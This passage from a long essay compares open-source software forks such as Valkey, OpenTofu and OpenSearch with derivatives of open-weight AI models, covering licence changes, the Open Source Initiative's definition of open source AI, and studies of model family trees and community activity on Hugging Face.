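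Owners don't usually block exchange between a project and its forks. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects and found that the originals merged 90% of the changes that forks proposed. But the median fork had proposed only about 7% of its commits. Many of the others adapt the software to the fork's own purpose and would have been of no use to the original. In a sample of 5,000 rejected proposals, only 17.3% raised any technical concern. More often, someone had already made the same change or the proposal broke the project's rules for contributions.

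The main drawback of separation is that some fixes made in one project never reach the other. Marlin, which is firmware for 3D printers, fixed one fault two years after its fork Ultimaker did. Zhu and colleagues checked 153 cases in which a security fix in one project seemed to be missing from a related one, and confirmed 83 of them as potential vulnerabilities.

Still, most forks evidently do not merge their work with the original's. This weakens the critics' objection that changes to weights may not combine as dependably as edits to code, because a model derivative that cannot merge with its original loses little that software forks rely on. The objection still applies within a fork, because a project with many contributors merges their edits all the time. LibreOffice did that and, unlike most forks, also merged changes from the original project, OpenOffice, for years.

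### Starting a fork and keeping it going

Copying a project on GitHub takes a few seconds, and most copies show no activity after the day they are made. Zhou and colleagues found that about one copy in 3,000 became a hard fork. Even among copies of 2,000 popular projects, Zhu and colleagues found that about one in 1,500 had at least ten stars, 100 commits of its own and some work in the past year.

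These ratios understate the chance that a serious attempt succeeds, because most people who click the fork button only want to propose a change or keep a bookmark. The survival rates among hard forks overstate it, because most forks had to show some months of work, outside contributors or public interest to be counted in either study. A group that announced a fork and gave up after a few weeks will usually appear in neither. The true chance must lie somewhere between one in thousands and one in two, and neither study measures it.

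Easier copying has not removed the harder parts of running a project. Robles and González-Barahona noted in 2012 that Git, the version-control system GitHub uses, gives every copier the complete history of the code, but the bug reports and mailing lists stay behind. The number of new forks on their list levelled off at about 20 a year even as the number of free software projects grew exponentially, though that may reflect how many forks Wikipedia's editors chose to write about.

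A project also needs people who will keep working on it. *Myth* (2024), a study of open-source projects that had lost their core developers, found that only 27% attracted new ones and carried on. A single developer was involved in 10,124 of the 10,518 recoveries it counted. Software that depends on one person, including a fork, can lapse without anyone announcing it. In 2025, a serious vulnerability came to light in async-tar, a component for unpacking archive files, and in its forks. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, effectively had no maintainer left. Many of its users had not noticed, and they had to move to another fork to get the fix.

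## When a fork makes a software owner change course

A fork can last for years without affecting the original owner's decisions, so the number of surviving forks doesn't show whether the right to fork restrains owners. Licence changes are a good test, because setting new terms for future versions is the software decision closest to a model developer's choice of what to release and how. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open source to more restrictive licences since 2018. A vendor here is a company whose main business is selling software or services built on the project. Foster examined three cases in which a fork followed within ten weeks. Two of the three owners later brought back an open licence, but both also said they had wanted the fork.

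### The argument that forks deter

David A. Wheeler has compared starting a fork to calling a vote of no confidence in a parliament or a strike in a labour dispute. The people who start one have to persuade everyone else to abandon the project's leaders. In *The Cautionary Tale of XFree86*, Wheeler (2004) thought that such votes were seldom as clear as the one against XFree86, whose developers and users left together for X.Org after an unpopular licence change. They got the licence terms they wanted only by replacing XFree86's leaders, who did not give way.

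Karl Fogel argues in the Producing OSS chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure* that the possibility of a fork usually matters more than actual forks do. He compares a project leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the whole territory at any time and move to the copy. A fork usually hurts both sides, so people become more willing to compromise as the danger of one grows. On this account, forks are rare because a leader whose bad decisions cause discontent will give way before anyone leaves.

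Nyman and Lindman argue in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (2013) that the right to fork protects a community against "hijacking", in which a commercial owner tries to make a project's code private. Their example is MariaDB, a fork of the database MySQL. Michael Widenius, MySQL's original developer, created the fork because he was worried about the database's future after Sun bought it and Oracle bought Sun. The fork gave users an alternative, but Oracle kept MySQL.

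The rarity of forks does not show that project leaders fear them, because forks would also be rare if they were too hard to carry out. Splitting a project over a small grievance would take so much work from the people threatening it that nobody need believe them. Owners also depend less on outsiders over time. Foster quotes the open source researcher Dirk Riehle, who argues that vendors drop open licences once their product has matured and they need the goodwill of open source less. If Riehle is right, the threat of a fork is weakest when owners are most tempted to drop an open licence.

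*Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) tracked 105 open source projects, mostly databases and other data tools, from 2018 to May 2026. Twenty-five went through at least one adverse event, such as a move to a restrictive licence or the removal of features to a paid product. Among projects with permissive licences, the rate was about 39% for those controlled by a single company and about 5% for those controlled by a foundation. Anyone could legally fork the projects in either group, so the right to fork cannot explain the difference. The owner's power to change the terms unilaterally explains it better, although nearly all the affected projects also had venture capital behind them, and the sample was not random. The figures also cannot include owners who considered a licence change but decided against it for fear of a fork.

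One attempted change in the catalogue failed without any fork. In April 2025 Synadia, the company behind the messaging system NATS, tried to withdraw it from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and put it under a restrictive licence. The foundation's charter blocked this, and the two sides settled on 1 May. But a foundation cannot stop every such change. In 2024 Buoyant, which employs all the core maintainers of the networking tool Linkerd, left the source code open but moved the stable, ready-to-run releases into a commercial product.

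### Three licence changes

The three projects in Foster's study are Elasticsearch, a search engine; Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed; and Terraform, which sets up servers and other infrastructure from configuration files. Their owners gave similar reasons for changing the licence. HashiCorp, which owned Terraform, complained about vendors that used open source projects for their own commercial goals without contributing anything material in return. Elastic complained about Amazon, which sold Elasticsearch as a service to its cloud customers. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Freeriding and Rebellion*, conclude from the same three cases that the owners used accusations of freeriding to justify changing the rules on their own.

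Elastic and Redis adopted the Server Side Public License (SSPL). It requires a company that offers the software as a service to publish the code of the whole system that runs the service, which cloud companies will not do. HashiCorp chose the Business Source License (BSL), which lets people read the code and use it for most purposes but not to compete with the owner's paid products. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, recognises neither licence.

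The table uses Foster's counts, except in the last row. A regular contributor made at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch, or at least five for Redis or Terraform.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence ended | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Regular contributors in the year before | 67 staff, 3 outsiders | 21 staff, 2 outsiders | 6 staff, 12 outsiders |
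| Regular contributors afterwards | 65 staff, 2 outsiders (one year) | 24 staff, 2 outsiders (one year) | 7 staff, no outsiders (six months) |
| Fork | OpenSearch, 12 April 2021 | OpenTofu, 25 August 2023 | Valkey, 28 March 2024 |
| Fork's first home | Amazon | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation |
| Fork's contributors who had worked on the original | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Open licence added again | 29 August 2024 | No | 1 May 2025 |

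Redis had the most to lose, because regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits in the year before the licence change, while its own staff made 28%. The staff added far more lines of code, but a few very large changes inflate that figure. The commit shares are hard to reconcile with the complaint about freeriding. Redis had also promised in 2018 that the project would always keep its old licence. After the change, regular contributors from Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson stopped contributing, though some made one to three final commits.

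Most of these people went to Valkey, which started from Redis 7.2.4 eight days after the change. In six months, 29 people from 10 companies contributed to Valkey, and 18 of them had contributed to Redis before. The total of 29 is slightly generous because it includes everyone at any organisation whose staff together made at least five commits, and Samsung's two people made exactly five between them. Thirteen contributors came from Amazon, and one developer at Tencent made 92 commits.

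HashiCorp had hardly any outside contributors to lose when it changed Terraform's licence. Only two had made commits in the year before, 13 small ones in total. The protest came from users. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to return to an open licence, and when it did not, some of the companies started a fork, OpenTofu. None of the fork's developers had ever contributed to Terraform, so they had to learn the code from scratch. Only 11 organisations made five or more commits in the first year, far fewer than had backed the manifesto. Ten employees of Spacelift wrote 55% of the added lines. Spacelift and the next largest contributors, env0 and Scalr, sell services for managing Terraform, and the new licence threatened their business. By January 2024 OpenTofu had a release that could directly replace Terraform, according to Voss in *The Terms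 You Did Not Sign*.

OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch, depended on one company, Amazon. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in early 2021 that it would create and maintain the fork, in part to keep its own services running. Nine of the fork's contributors had worked on Elasticsearch, five of them as Amazon employees. One of the nine had left Elastic for Amazon in November 2020, before the licence change. In the fork's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the added lines.

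Foster thinks OpenSearch became more diverse, citing a fall in the share of lines from Amazon's regular contributors to 63% by the year to September 2024, but their share of commits rose from 34% in the first year to 49% in the last. The share of commits from regular outsiders slipped from 15% to 13%, and one person at Aiven wrote about three quarters of the lines that regular outsiders added in that last year. Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

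Foster chose these cases because they led to forks, which most licence changes do not. Of about 18 relicensed projects, Foster found lasting forks of only five. The two not among these cases are Elastic's Kibana and HashiCorp's Vault, whose forks arose from the same two companies' licence changes.

### Why two owners went back

In August 2024 Elastic added an open source licence, the AGPL, to the two restrictive ones it already offered. Redis did the same with Redis 8 in May 2025. The AGPL is a copyleft licence that also covers online services, so anyone who lets others use a modified version over a network must offer those users its source code. Both projects had earlier been under permissive licences without this requirement, so the owners restored only some of the permissions they had removed. The forks kept the permissive terms, so an owner can still take code from the fork, but the fork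 cannot take the owner's new code without accepting the AGPL. Similarly, code could pass from OpenOffice to LibreOffice but not back.

Elastic said in its announcement that it had changed the licence in 2021 knowing that a fork would follow, and that the plan had worked. It said that Amazon was now fully committed to a product with a different name, that customers had mostly stopped confusing the two, and that Elastic felt safe enough to be open source again. It denied that the original change had been a mistake.

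Elastic has every reason to describe its change of mind as a plan, but Foster's figures support parts of its account. Amazon did put many people to work on OpenSearch, and Elastic lost almost no contributors, because it had almost none from outside. If the account is true, the fork contributed to the reversal by taking away the competitor that the restrictive licence was aimed at, and Elastic need not have feared the fork itself. Elastic may also have lost little by dropping the restriction. Foster cites Stephens, of the analyst firm RedMonk, who looked at several vendors that had changed licences and found no evidence that the change improved their financial results.

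Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), also wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the earlier license change had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had rejoined the company in November 2024, pushed for the AGPL internally. Writing as antirez, he said that in practice the community had never accepted the SSPL. He also wanted to publish his own new code for Redis as open source. He did not take credit for the reversal, because colleagues had been arguing for the AGPL since before he returned.

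His post does not mention Valkey, but Redis had lost all its regular outside contributors, most of them to that fork, which their employers supported. "Community" in these statements must at least include those people. The fork and the loss of goodwill came from the same event, and nothing in the public record separates their effects. Redis is the best evidence among the three cases that a fork can push an owner to change course, but the change took more than a year, and the developers who had left for Valkey kept their separate project. Some outsiders remained sceptical. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, had welcomed Elastic's return in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source, but can it regain the community's trust*, but in The Stack's *Redis reverts to open source* she called Redis one of the biggest culprits in undermining open source and wondered how long it would stay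 this time.

HashiCorp has not returned Terraform to an open-source license. Every release since version 1.6.0 has come out under the BSL, according to Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)*, and the licensor is now IBM, which completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025. IBM had earlier supported OpenBao, the fork of HashiCorp's Vault, as Geerling points out in *Corporate Open Source is Dead*, but it has not reopened Terraform since buying the company. It continues to invest in the product. In October, Chen (2026) announced new features in *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*, including tools for controlling what AI agents may do to a company's infrastructure.

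Massow (2026), in *OpenTofu vs. Terraform*, puts OpenTofu's downloads at 9.8 million by March 2026, up 300% in a year. Automated systems often download the same program again for each job, so OpenTofu must have far fewer users than downloads.

It is not clear why HashiCorp and IBM have not changed course as Elastic did. Neither they nor Elastic depended on outside contributors, so losing contributors can't explain the difference. Terraform's users may have had little reason to protest, since Spacelift notes that the BSL doesn't affect most of them because they run Terraform only on their own infrastructure. Another possibility is that Amazon's departure ended the conflict Elastic had complained of, whereas the companies behind OpenTofu still compete with Terraform for the same customers. It may also be too early to tell, since Elastic took more than three and a half years to add the AGPL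 and Terraform has been under the BSL for a little over three.

Fogel's prediction was that leaders compromise first. None of these three did, and Elastic went ahead in full expectation of a fork.

### Node.js and io.js

Node.js lets programmers run JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. It was open source, but its development depended on money from Joyent, a cloud-hosting company. MakeUseOf reported at the time of the split that many contributors felt Joyent had too much control. They were also impatient with slow releases. The last new stable series had come out in March 2013, and its successor had still not appeared by late 2014.

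Joyent set up an advisory board in autumn 2014, but this did not satisfy its critics. That December, several core Node.js developers started a fork called io.js. A technical committee of contributors ran the fork, which released its first version in January 2015 and several more soon after. In February, Joyent and several large companies that relied on Node.js, including IBM and Microsoft, announced that they would create an independent foundation for the project. The io.js committee voted in May to join the foundation, and in September the reunited project released Node.js 4.0, which combined the two code bases.

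Joyent changed course within about nine months of the fork, and the developers who had left got what they had asked for. Joyent could not easily replace those developers. Large users wanted a single version of Node.js and were ready to pay for a neutral place to develop it. Merging the two versions was also technically and legally easy, because they had been separate for less than a year and io.js had kept the same licence. The fork was not the only cause, since Joyent had begun to make concessions before the fork.

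Producing OSS gives a similar explanation for the reunion of the compiler GCC with its fork EGCS. EGCS accepted changes faster than GCC did, and some major operating system distributors began to package it as their standard compiler. If GCC's maintainers had then kept the name for themselves, everyone would have switched to EGCS anyway. In both cases the owner still had the recognised name, which the fork wanted, and the fork had the working developers, so each side had a reason to settle. Elastic and Redis, by contrast, had kept their staff and products, and the cloud companies could do without the old names.

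### What a strong fork needs

Five conditions recur in these cases. LibreOffice met all of them when it left OpenOffice.

1. A legal right to the latest version. Valkey could start from code that was practically current. The right does not extend to whatever the owner writes next. OpenTofu's developers cannot copy features from newer versions of Terraform, so they must write their own, and the common starting point gets older every year.

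2. Developers who know the code and move. Valkey is the model here. KeyDB, an earlier fork of Redis from 2019, had the same legal right and a technical advantage, since it can spread work over several processor cores. But af Rosenschöld, Awaysheh and Awad (2025), in *Next Generation Cloud-Native In-Memory Stores*, rate its development activity as low and doubt its future. OpenTofu shows that newcomers can stand in for experienced developers, provided somebody pays them while they learn.

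3. A payer. Amazon could carry OpenSearch for three years because it was selling the software to its own customers. Spacelift and its allies had a similar motive. All three forks had companies behind them that would have lost revenue without one, and a fork that only helps volunteers or small users cannot count on that.

4. Cheap switching for users. Valkey accepts the same commands and configuration files as Redis, so a company can replace one with the other with minimal changes to its programs. In tests by af Rosenschöld and colleagues it also handled 15% to 38% more requests, although they compared it with a Redis version from before the licence change. Garnet, which Microsoft wrote from scratch, was about twice as fast as Redis but supports only 70% of its commands, and programs that use the rest need substantial rewriting. Switching becomes harder as two versions grow apart. Teams that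 are choosing between Terraform and OpenTofu in 2026 have to check their existing integrations and how each tool protects its stored data, according to Chizhik (2026), in *OpenTofu vs Terraform*.

5. A neutral home and name. Valkey and OpenTofu began at the Linux Foundation and drew contributors from 10 and 11 organisations, whereas OpenSearch under Amazon had two regular outside contributors in its first year. Foster attributes this to neutral foundations, which rival companies trust more than they trust each other. The comparison is confounded, because several companies founded each of the other two forks and Amazon founded OpenSearch alone. The name matters because whoever holds the trademark decides which project counts as the original. All three forks had to win users under a new name, and io.js got the old one back only because Joyent agreed to share control.

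OpenTofu meets all of these conditions except that its developers were new to the code, and HashiCorp has kept the licence it chose for Terraform in 2023. A strong fork protects the people who join it, but the owner changes course only if it needs something those people took with them.

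## What a model developer hands over, and what people build from it

Newcomers to OpenTofu could learn how Terraform worked by reading its code, because HashiCorp had published the same source code that its own programmers edited. People who want to continue developing an open-weight model get the finished weights, which nobody can read like source code, but usually not the training data, the training code or most of the tests. People have still made an enormous number of derivatives, but few seem to have become lasting projects.

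### Source code and weights as working material

Programmers who fork a project can find the lines that produce a feature, look up who wrote them, change them, and run the project's tests to see whether anything else broke. A model's weights have no comparable lines or record of authorship to look up. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) point out in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that people can attribute lines of code to someone and argue about them, whereas a model obscures the individual choices that led to its output.

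Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that comparing AI to open source software misleads policymakers. Openness was easy to define for software because nearly all of a project's value lay in its source code. The three writers count eight components in an AI system, including computing hardware, data, code, weights and the people who do the work, and a developer can open or close each one separately. The code includes inference code, which runs the finished model, and training code, which produces the weights. Outsiders need some version of the inference code to use the weights, but a developer can keep the training code private without inconveniencing most users.

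| | Fork of a software project | Derivative of an open-weight model | Derivative of a fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Source code | Weights | Weights |
| Can people read it? | Yes | No | No |
| Record of how the original came about | Usually the full history of changes | A general description | Training data and training code |
| The original developer's tests | Usually included | Mostly private | Often published |
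| Rebuilding the original | Minutes or hours of computing | Impossible without the data | A new training run |

An outsider can fine-tune a model's finished weights to adjust its manner or teach it a skill, just as the developer does. But to take a body of text out of the model's training, change its architecture or build a larger version, the developer goes back to the data and the training code, which outsiders usually cannot get.

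### The argument over whether a model can be forked

The Open Source Initiative had to deal with this problem when it wrote a definition of open source AI, which it released in October 2024. Its older definition for software, like the GNU Project's, turns on the preferred form for making changes, and nobody had agreed what that form was for AI. The Open Source Initiative settled on three elements:

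- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system
- the complete source code used to train and run the system
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings

Developers must say where to get any training data that is public or for sale. They may withhold data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records, if they describe it thoroughly.

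The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* connects these requirements with forking, saying that open source should let anyone "meaningfully fork" a system without asking permission. That requires the training code, because there is no standard training program to use instead, as there are standard compilers for ordinary software. Someone with all three elements could, for instance, remove the non-public data from the training set and train a new model on the rest, which would be impossible with only the weights.

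Some critics think the definition asks for too little. The open source lawyer Richard Fontana says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that strong arguments remain for treating training data as the AI equivalent of source code. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that helps organisations manage their use of open source, collects similar objections in a presentation. The Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if its developers held back the training data, even personal medical data, though it might excuse people for using the application. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. The Initiative replies that the data is not an AI system's source code, because nobody programs the system's behaviour line by line, and that a stricter rule would confine open source AI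 to a tiny niche.

Voss's *The Model You Cannot Fork* concludes that nobody can fork an open-weight model. Forking a system, Voss argues, requires both the right and the ability to take it apart and rebuild it. Model licences occasionally grant the right, but the ability is almost always missing, because developers keep the data and the training process to themselves and hardly anyone else could pay for a new training run. Voss's hardest case is Mistral, a French company that releases its flagship models under the permissive Apache licence, but even its customers don't get what they would need to rebuild the model.

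Other critics think the definition asks for too much. One objection in the OSPO Alliance's presentation is that thousands of Llama derivatives have new capabilities even though Meta withheld its training code, so people evidently do not need that code to fork a model. Voss accepts part of this. A team that downloads weights can run them on its own machines, tune them for purposes their maker never sold them for, and keep them after a subscription would have lapsed. Under a licence like Apache, it needs nobody's permission to do so.

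Voss's test is harder than the one that software forks have had to pass. LibreOffice's founders started from OpenOffice's latest code and could take any next step that Sun's or Oracle's programmers could have taken. People with only a model's weights can take some of the developer's next steps, as the Llama derivatives show, but those derivatives are no evidence that anyone outside Meta could have used Llama 3 to produce the next Llama.

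### Licences with conditions, and the doubt about copyright

Model developers choose between standard software licences and their own terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model under MIT, a permissive licence like Apache's. Custom licences often contain conditions that no free software licence could include. Nobel and colleagues describe two such conditions in Meta's Llama licence. A company with more than 700 million monthly users must get a separate licence from Meta, and an acceptable use policy lists prohibited uses.

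Choksi and colleagues add that the Llama 3 licence forbids people to train other models on Llama 3's output and requires fine-tuned versions to carry "Llama 3" in their names. Free software owners usually ask forks not to use the original name. Meta's naming rule advertises its model and makes it harder for a derivative to acquire its own identity.

Developers also change their terms between versions. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reported in September 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had put its Kimi K3 model under stricter terms than K2. Alibaba relaxed its terms for the smaller version of Qwen 3.8-Max by releasing it under Apache, but kept commercial restrictions on a much larger one. People who have K2 can still use it under the older terms, just as Valkey's developers could still use the last open version of Redis.

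Licences for model weights rest on an uncertain legal basis. A software licence works because copyright gives the author exclusive rights, which the licence lets others use on certain conditions. RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. Caldeira (2025), an executive at Red Hat, considers weights data rather than code, which makes the effect of a software licence on them ambiguous. The Open Source Initiative takes no position and asks developers for an explicit assurance that the weights are free for everyone.

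If courts decide that copyright does not protect weights, permissive licences will have granted permission nobody needed, and copyleft licences will be hard to enforce. Developers with custom terms would have to rely mainly on contract law, which normally binds only people who accepted the contract, so someone who got the files from a third party might owe the developer nothing. Such copies are easy to find. Meta requires people to request access to Llama 3 on Hugging Face, and when it rejected some requests, others in the discussion directed the rejected applicants to re-uploaded copies.

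The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence covers any code, data or weights a developer chooses to publish. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026. NVIDIA already uses it for 19 models. By September the debate had reached more than 90 messages, and RedMonk thought objections to some of the licence's definitions might still prevent its approval.

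People who publish derivatives often ignore the terms they received. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the stated licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models on Hugging Face and found a difference in about 15%. Most changes were from restrictive licences to open ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires people to pass the agreement on with any derivative, but uploaders most often replaced it with Apache or MIT, although they have no power to release a model from Google's conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the demand for openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness seems at least as likely an explanation, since many uploaders let software fill in the description of their models.

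### Who answers for a modified model

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Voss points out that the summary is required for openly licensed models as well. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who significantly modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model. A change normally counts as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

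Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that and quantization even less, so most people who make derivatives have none of a provider's duties. Those who exceed the threshold are responsible only for their own changes. The threshold is also a rough legal measure of independence, by which almost every derivative is still a version of somebody else's model.

Liability is less clear in the United States. Nobel and colleagues write that open licences almost always disclaim liability, and that once a component has spread, a harm often cannot be traced to one person who controlled the component. Lawsuits are still a risk, far more so for individuals and small teams than for large companies, which can afford to defend themselves.

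### Fully open models

A fully open model is the closest equivalent to source code. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models, along with weights saved partway through training. Olmo was one of five systems that passed when volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, though the Initiative does not treat this as certification. Marin, a project Stanford researchers launched in 2025, goes further by planning its experiments in public on GitHub, so outsiders can question a decision before the training run. This is closer to how a free software project works than anything the large open-weight developers offer.

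These models are a small part of the field. In June 2026 the G7 governments published a four-tier scale, which TechTarget compares with RedMonk's May 2026 survey of 68 models. Of the 40 models that were not closed, none reached the top two tiers, "open source AI" and "open source AI with open data". Half were open-weight, and the other half had weights that people could download only under restrictions. RedMonk either did not survey Olmo or judged that it fell short. The largest version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, had 32 billion weights, while RedMonk lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion.

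Longpre and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data also fell, from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Most models downloaded in 2022 were small ones for classifying and searching text, so part of the decline reflects a change in what people use AI for.

Training data and code also do not make the weights readable. Voss observes that a single team can understand all of a well-kept program by reading it, but nobody can do that with weights, however freely licensed. According to the Open Source Initiative, even a system's creators find it hard to repeat its training reliably. A fully open model gives outsiders the means to make a new model in the same way, but they would have to pay for the training.

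### The family trees on Hugging Face

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that Hugging Face now hosts more than two million models, but warns that publicly available models are not always open. Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million of the models on Hugging Face in 2025. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the model it came from, and the researchers used these tags to join models into family trees. Any derivative whose maker left out the tag is missing from its tree.

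Some of the trees reach nearly 40 generations, but most growth happens close to the root. The researchers counted 191,072 links from a model to its fine-tuned version. The starting model was itself a fine-tune in 40,922 cases (21%), and the chain was at least three steps long in 10,965 (6%). The other 79% started from a model with no recorded parent, usually the developer's own release. Most people therefore don't build on each other's derivatives, whereas a developer who joins LibreOffice works on top of everyone else's changes.

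A model card is the page where a developer describes a model. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent model's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Laufer and colleagues also compared the models' descriptions. They found that the descriptions of two fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other more than either resembles the parent's, which they had not expected from the comparison with biological families. Fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and looser licences. This suggests that people adapt models to a few common uses. If most derivatives expressed disagreement with the developer, one might expect them to vary more, although comparing descriptions cannot show whether the models behave differently.

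### Who holds influence

Longpre and colleagues analyzed Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models accounting for 97.6% of all downloads. For most comparisons they counted only downloads in a model's first year, because automated programs keep downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

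Models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together made up 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The share for all companies fell from 69% to 37%, while the share for people with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. The shift began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Thousands of people made their own versions of it and added artistic styles.

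These figures depend on who gets the credit when someone downloads a modified model, so they may not show that power has passed from developers to the people who modify their models. In the year to August 2025, a group called lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads of newly created models, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. Together, lmstudio-community and two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22%. Such groups mostly convert other developers' models into formats that run efficiently on users' machines.

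Intermediaries that package models have much the same kind of influence as the Linux distributions that brought LibreOffice many of its users. They help decide which models are easy to get, and a developer might well care whether they package its latest one. But they rarely change what a model does, and they have nothing new to package if developers stop releasing weights. If packaged models were credited to their original developers, much of the apparent shift to intermediaries would disappear.

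Concentration among the original developers was also rising again by 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of recent downloads, and Chinese developers overtook American ones, with 17.1% against 15.8%. RedMonk cites a later report in which Chinese open-weight models grew from 4.5% of business use in early 2025 to 63% by summer 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Longpre and colleagues had chosen not to use OpenRouter's figures because they cover a limited range of models and users, so the size of that jump is doubtful, but both sources show a shift toward Chinese models.

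### Six weeks of activity

Choksi and colleagues asked whether communities form around models as they do around software. Every model on Hugging Face has a tab for discussions and proposed changes, much like a project on GitHub. The researchers collected everything posted there between May 2022 and December 2024 for 1,122,334 models by 247,838 authors. They found that 94,997 models, or 8.5%, had received any comments or proposed changes. Among those, activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

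Most of the contributions that models did attract concerned their documentation. Outsiders can correct a description but have little opportunity to improve finished weights. Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, was an exception. Its maintainer answered requests, and outsiders sent substantial technical changes. Among the most persistently active models, it was also the only one that Choksi and colleagues rated open in both its training process and its permitted uses. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that people contribute more when they can see how a model was made.

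The more people took part in a model's discussions, the more steeply activity tended to decline, and nearly all large communities shrank drastically. Choksi and colleagues give the example of people who use a toolkit called MLX to run models on Apple computers. These users gather around each new release, discuss how to get it working, and leave for the next one. The researchers write that free software would need a split like the one between OpenOffice and LibreOffice every 50 days to match this pattern.

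The study measures conversation on one site, so it can miss development that happens elsewhere. EleutherAI, a research group with many contributors, does most of its work on the chat service Discord and uses Hugging Face mainly to store weights. A company can also keep improving a derivative without discussing it publicly.

### Derivatives and the four marks of a fork

A typical derivative has three of the four marks almost automatically. Its weights form a separate branch, the uploader has to give it a name, and Hugging Face supplies a page, a discussion tab and a version history. This takes no more effort than pressing GitHub's fork button. The fourth mark, a developer community, is usually absent. Uploaders in Choksi and colleagues' data had published four or five models each on average, yet the average discussed model drew only two participants, including people who only asked a question.

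None of the three studies counts how many derivatives have a name, a team and a second version. The 8.5% of models with any discussion probably overstates the share with a visible team, because one comment was enough to qualify and the figure includes the big developers' own releases. Second versions are harder to trace because a team may improve its derivative by starting again from a newer base model, which puts the two versions in different family trees.

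Only about one in 3,000 GitHub copies became a hard fork. At that rate, the 191,072 fine-tunes would include about 60, so a tiny share of hard forks among them would not in itself set models apart from software.

OrangeMix, a family of models for drawing anime, comes close to being a fork. One person, under the name WarriorMama777, built it from Stable Diffusion. It has its own name and several versions, and it was among the most persistently active models that Choksi and colleagues found. But its followers are users who trade advice on getting good pictures, and a single person decides what goes into it. Its page also includes a warning that some of its ingredients derive from a leaked model, so its legal footing is weaker than that of any fork described so far.

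Many other products of the Stable Diffusion community are adapters, small files of extra weights that a user loads on top of the original model. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, just as the mods that Robles and González-Barahona left out of their count don't work without the original software.

Choksi and colleagues conclude that forking will probably never give people the leverage over model developers that it gives them in free software, because the community will already have moved on. Their evidence is too narrow for a "never", since it ends in 2024 and covers one site. Still, it shows people leaving in a way that the software cases did not include. The people who left OpenOffice took its code because they wanted to keep using and improving it, whereas people who tire of a model usually switch to a newer one, often from another developer, and don't need to copy the old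 one.

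## Why changes to weights do not merge like changes to code

One reason so few models attract a lasting group of contributors may be technical. Programmers can work on the same files at the same time because Git combines their edits and other people can check the result. People who fine-tune the same model separately end up with several very large files of numbers, which they can combine only within limits. A fork's developers might want to combine work for three purposes: to reunite with the upstream, to take in its later work, or to pool their own work.

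### How programmers merge edits

Suppose a shop uses a five-line program, and Anna and Ben each take a copy. Anna raises the discount from 10 euros to 15, and Ben adds a label to the printed result.

| Line | Common ancestor | Anna's copy | Ben's copy | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `price = 100` | unchanged | unchanged | `price = 100` |
| 2 | `discount = 10` | `discount = 15` | unchanged | `discount = 15` |
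| 3 | `tax = 0.20` | unchanged | unchanged | `tax = 0.20` |
| 4 | `total = (price - discount) * (1 + tax)` | unchanged | unchanged | `total = (price - discount) * (1 + tax)` |
| 5 | `print(total)` | unchanged | `print("Total:", total)` | `print("Total:", total)` |

Git compares both copies with their common ancestor, the version from which they started. If only one person changed a line, Git keeps that change. Without the ancestor, Git could detect that line 2 differs but not which of the two numbers is new. If Anna had changed the discount to 15 and Ben to 20, Git would mark the line as a conflict, and somebody would have to choose.

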